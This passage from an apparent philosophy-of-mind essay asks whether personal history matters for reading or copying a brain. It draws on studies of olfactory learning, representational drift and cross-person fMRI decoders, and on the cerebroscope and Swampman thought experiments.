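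A mouse's brain activity when it smells something can also depend on whether that smell has been followed by a reward. In *Value-related learning in the olfactory bulb occurs through pathway-dependent perisomatic inhibition* (2024), thirsty mice smelled one odour for a second and received water two seconds after it ended, while another odour was followed by no water. The rewarded odour came to inhibit many of the olfactory bulb's mitral cells, which send its output to the rest of the brain. In *Learning improves decoding of odor identity with phase-referenced oscillations* (2020), Losacco, Ramirez-Gordillo and colleagues measured the strength of fast rhythms at particular phases of a slower one. As mice learned, the response grew for rewarded odours and shrank for unrewarded ones, and it became easier to tell from the rhythms which odour was present.

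An animal's history can evidently shape its brain activity even while it is unconscious. *Olfactory bulb encoding during learning under anesthesia* (2014) reports recordings made with a grid of 24 electrodes in anaesthetised animals. The researchers presented the smell of ginger together with carbon disulphide, a chemical in rodents' breath that marks a food as safe. Afterwards the response to ginger was larger, but only in the rear half of the grid. The influence of history is therefore a poor candidate for what separates conscious states from unconscious ones.

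It is also unclear what the rabbit experienced, because it can't tell us. Sawdust may have smelled different once the animal had learned about banana, as coffee may taste different to someone who has come to like it. If so, the new pattern went with a new experience, and Freeman's result doesn't show that one experience can have several patterns.

Freeman thought that patterns shaped by context and history could still be modelled. In *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, Skarda and Freeman (1987) modelled the dynamics behind odour recognition and suggested that brains may use mechanisms like those of connectionist networks. These are programs made of simple units whose connections change with training, so their responses also depend on their history. Two such networks trained on the same inputs in different orders can respond differently to the same smell.

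### Patterns that drift

Neural patterns can change even when an animal has nothing new to learn, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, many neurons fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues published recordings of thousands of hippocampal neurons in mice that repeatedly explored a familiar space. On any two days, the sets of neurons that represented the space overlapped by only about 15 to 25 per cent. The neurons that recurred kept their preferred spots, and enough of them recurred for the researchers to work out the mouse's location even weeks later.

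Carl Schoonover and colleagues found a more thorough change in 2021. They followed single neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex, which receives signals from the olfactory bulb, for about a month. On any given day, software could use the neurons' activity to identify the odour the animal was smelling. But the accuracy of software trained on the first day's recordings was close to chance by day 32. Smelling an odour every day slowed the drift, which sped up again when the daily exposure stopped. Teaching the mice to fear an odour didn't prevent the drift.

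An invented example shows how a brain could still tell smells apart while this happened. Each digit shows whether one of five neurons fires.

| Odour | Day 1 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 11000 | 00110 |
| Orange | 11100 | 01110 |
| Petrol | 00011 | 10001 |

On day 30, lemon activates none of the neurons that it activated on day 1. Software that chose the closest match from day 1 would misidentify it as petrol, because petrol's day 1 pattern differs from the new lemon pattern in two digits and lemon's differs in four. But the relations between the odours haven't changed. On both days, lemon and orange differ in one digit, lemon and petrol in four, and orange and petrol in all five. The neurons have exchanged roles, and a brain region that receives their signals could still identify the odours if its connections changed to match.

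Real drift is less tidy than this and varies with the stimulus. In 2021 Tyler Marks and Michael Goard reported that neurons in the mouse's visual cortex kept much the same responses to moving stripes for weeks, while their responses to a repeated natural film drifted. Some measured drift may also come from changes in the animal's alertness or behaviour.

If human brains drift in a similar way, the smell of lemon can't depend on a particular set of active neurons, because lemons smell much the same to people from month to month. The time-bin model is consistent with this, since it allows any suitable neurons to deliver a signature. But the drift studies compared which neurons responded and how strongly, so they provide no evidence that a sequence of precisely timed signals stayed constant.

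Drift also makes copying a person easier in one respect. An engineer would have to reproduce the whole network as it was at one moment, with its patterns in the right relations to one another, rather than find the person's permanent lemon pattern, which may not exist.

### Decoders that work on other people

If a brain's patterns made sense only in light of its own history, software trained on one person's brain should be useless on another's, and for a long time it nearly was. Rainey, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Recording, Mind-Reading, and Neurotechnology*, describe an experiment in which software identified which picture a person was looking at with over 90 per cent accuracy, but only by choosing from a known set. In a dream study, Yukiyasu Kamitani's team needed 30 to 45 hours of interviews with each participant to recognise a small number of objects. Rainey and colleagues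 argue that thoughts occur within a model of the world from one person's point of view, and that researchers can't straightforwardly use brain signals to transfer this model from one person to another.

Researchers have since become much better at carrying over at least the coarse parts from one brain to another. In 2025 Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth reported a decoder that turns functional MRI scans into a running paraphrase of what someone is hearing. They trained it on people who had listened to about ten hours of stories in the scanner. A new person needed only about 70 minutes in the scanner and could spend them watching silent animated films. By comparing how the different brains had responded to the same films, the software worked out how activity in one corresponded to activity in another, then applied the existing decoder.

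At best, the decoder captured the gist of what was said. When a storyteller said she was a waitress in an ice-cream parlour and didn't want to stay one, the decoder produced a remark about a boring job that involved taking orders. Its output was related in meaning to the original more often than expected by chance.

Picture decoders can also transfer from one person to another. Paul Scotti and colleagues showed in 2024 that software trained on scans from seven people needed about an hour of scans from an eighth, instead of the 40 hours earlier methods had used. It could then pick out the picture the eighth person had seen from 300 candidates about four times in five.

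This is good evidence against the strongest claim about personal history. Two adults with different lives have enough in common that software can translate between their brain activity after both watch an hour of the same films, without any record of their childhoods. But the method is designed to find what people share. It could detect that someone was thinking about a dog and miss that the dog reminded her of one that bit her. Functional MRI also can't show whether two people's spikes follow the same sequence.

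The decoders recover content rather than experience. They match brain activity to words or pictures that conscious volunteers have heard or seen, and they would match it just as well if the same activity could occur in someone who felt nothing. The olfactory bulb of an anaesthetised animal also carries information about odours.

In *Good News from Neurology*, Fallon discusses Scott Routley, a patient diagnosed as being in a vegetative state who answered questions from inside a scanner. Doctors asked him to imagine playing tennis for "no" and walking around his house for "yes". When they asked whether he was in pain, his scan matched the earlier scans of imagined tennis. The doctors understood this as "I am not in pain" because they had agreed the signal with him beforehand, not because they had read that sentence in his brain. Fallon accepts that Routley communicated, but warns that his answer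 doesn't reveal how rich his experience was.

### The cerebroscope

The neuroscientist Steven Rose argued that even a perfect recording of someone's brain activity would be unintelligible without that person's past. He used an imaginary device called a cerebroscope, which records the activity of every neuron in a brain, millisecond by millisecond. In a passage that Rainey and colleagues quote, he says that a recording of his brain as he sees a red bus wouldn't be enough to identify the experience. The device might be able to decode the activity only if it had been attached to his brain and body since conception, or at least since birth, to capture "my entire neural and hormonal life history".

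This fits Rose's general approach. In his London Review of Books review of Rose's *The 21st-Century Brain*, Ian Hacking notes that Steven Pinker and Daniel Dennett ask how someone would design an instrument like the brain, whereas for Rose the question is simply historical.

Fallon thinks that even a recording of brain activity from birth would not be enough to establish what the activity is about. He imagines a cerebroscope in the brain of a London pedestrian who often has to dodge buses. Whenever she sees one coming, her brain is in state X, and state Y follows as she steps aside. The recording can show that Y tends to follow X, but not that X has to do with buses. If a fear response always accompanied X, the recording couldn't show which activity was the fear and which was the sight of the bus.

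Fallon is right about a device that records only the brain, but researchers have more than brain recordings to work with. In a 2011 experiment by Jack Gallant's team, which Fallon also describes, volunteers watched film trailers in a scanner, and a computer used both the films and the scans to model each person's responses. It could then roughly reconstruct new trailers from the scans alone. If the pedestrian cooperated, a researcher could show her buses in a film, where they posed no danger, and frighten her with something else. The researcher could then distinguish her brain's response to buses from its response to fear without looking into her past.

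So Rose's argument overstates how much history is needed to read a brain, at least for content as simple as a bus. The argument is also about reading a brain, which isn't necessary for copying one. Someone can photocopy a letter in a language they don't know, and the copy will mean as much to its recipient as the original. Similarly, an engineer who reproduced a brain exactly wouldn't need to know which of its patterns had to do with buses.

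The brain has no complete record of its own past either. Recording 40 years of activity in 86 billion neurons, at one bit per neuron per millisecond, would take about 14 zettabytes. If neurons fired ten times a second on average, ideal compression might reduce that to about one zettabyte. Storing the synapses of a human-sized model takes about 1.2 petabytes, roughly a millionth as much. These numbers are crude, but they suggest that a person's brain has lost almost all the details of how it came to be the way it is, even though the person can still recognise a bus.

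### Swampman

The natural reply to all these arguments is that history matters only through the traces it has left in the present brain. Some of these traces last much longer than others.

| Trace | How long it lasts, roughly |
|---|---|
| The voltage across a neuron's membrane | Tens of milliseconds |
| Short-term changes in the strength of a synapse | Up to minutes |
| Levels of neuromodulators and hormones | Seconds to hours |
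| Lasting changes in synapses and wiring | Days to a lifetime |

If a copy had all of these right, it would respond to everything from then on as the original would, apart from noise. Likewise, under Kanai and Ma's rule for identifying a system's states, once two histories have led to the same state, nothing the system does later depends on which of them occurred.

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that tests this reply. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, which Davidson calls Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends by name and goes back to work on Davidson's articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

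Davidson thought that Swampman would nevertheless mean nothing by his words and would have no thoughts. He can't recognise a friend, since he has never met her. He means nothing by "house", since he has never learned to call anything by that name. Davidson's claim was about the content of words and thoughts, so someone could accept it and still hold that Swampman has conscious experiences.

Fred Dretske went further in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). He held that an experience is a kind of representation, and that a state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it. A fuel gauge can be wrong because its function is to show how much fuel is in the tank. Dretske thought that the senses get their functions from evolution. Swampman's eyes did not evolve, so on this view nothing in his head has the function of indicating anything, and Dretske accepted that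 Swampman would have no experiences.

If a thing's history is part of what makes it the kind of thing it is, a perfect duplicate may not be the same kind of thing. A banknote that matches a real one atom for atom is still a forgery if it didn't come from the mint. But a banknote's status depends on what people agree to accept, and a toothache doesn't seem to depend on any agreement. Suppose Swampman steps on a nail. The same signals reach the same brain areas as in an ordinary person, and he shouts and clutches his foot. According to Dretske, he feels nothing, because he has no evolutionary history. He would also sincerely insist that it hurt, so he would be even more mistaken about himself than Joe in Chalmers's replacement argument.

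Dretske could reply that intuitions about freak lightning are weak evidence, and that a theory which explains ordinary experience well can be allowed an odd result in a case that will never happen. That is fair, but the result still has to be tolerable, and it is hard to see what the missing ancestors would have added to the pain. It is more plausible that history affects the conscious state through the traces it leaves. Davidson has a stronger case about content, because whether a memory is of a real wedding depends on whether there was one, and we couldn't settle that by examining the brain alone.

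Swampman resembles Davidson by accident, but a machine copy of a particular person would have its organisation because the person's brain had it. A copied map can still show the way to the station because its lines derive, through the original, from a survey of the streets. Dretske might insist that functions don't pass from evolved tissue to a computer in this way. But the copy would still have a history that ran through the original person, and someone who thinks history matters would need to explain why this history is the wrong kind.

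### What dreams suggest about the present

A brain's surroundings change from moment to moment, and a simulated brain would need some substitute for them. Dreams suggest that this substitute could be quite minimal. Dresp-Langley cites Stephen LaBerge's view that dreaming of doing something is equivalent to doing it in terms of the underlying brain functions. A dreamer can apparently experience walking through a crowded street with their eyes closed and their limbs almost still.

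Sleepers still take in some information from their senses. In 1958 William Dement and Edward Wolpert sprayed cold water on people during dreaming sleep, and in about 42 per cent of cases the dreams reported afterwards seemed to include it. Tones had an effect only 9 per cent of the time. In 2021 Karen Konkoly and colleagues asked questions, including simple sums, of people who knew they were dreaming, and the dreamers answered by moving their eyes or face. They answered correctly in about 18 per cent of 158 attempts, and most of the questions got no response. The body also sends the brain signals about breathing and heartbeat throughout sleep. So dreams are evidence that a brain can be conscious without most current information from the senses, but not that it could be conscious with no input at all.

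Some philosophers hold that experience depends on active engagement with the world. Alva Noë has suggested that dreams are less stable than perception because there is no world to keep them steady. Printed words in a dream, for instance, often change when the dreamer looks at them again. That would explain why a brain without input might have unstable experiences, but it wouldn't show that such a brain has no experiences.

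Past experience shapes dreams much more than present surroundings do. People dream of places they know, and most people who have been blind from birth report dreams with sounds, touch and smells but no visual images. Their history limits the content of their dreams, but they are still conscious while dreaming. To reproduce one person's dream, engineers might need only a very simple simulated room, but they would need a detailed model of that person's synapses.
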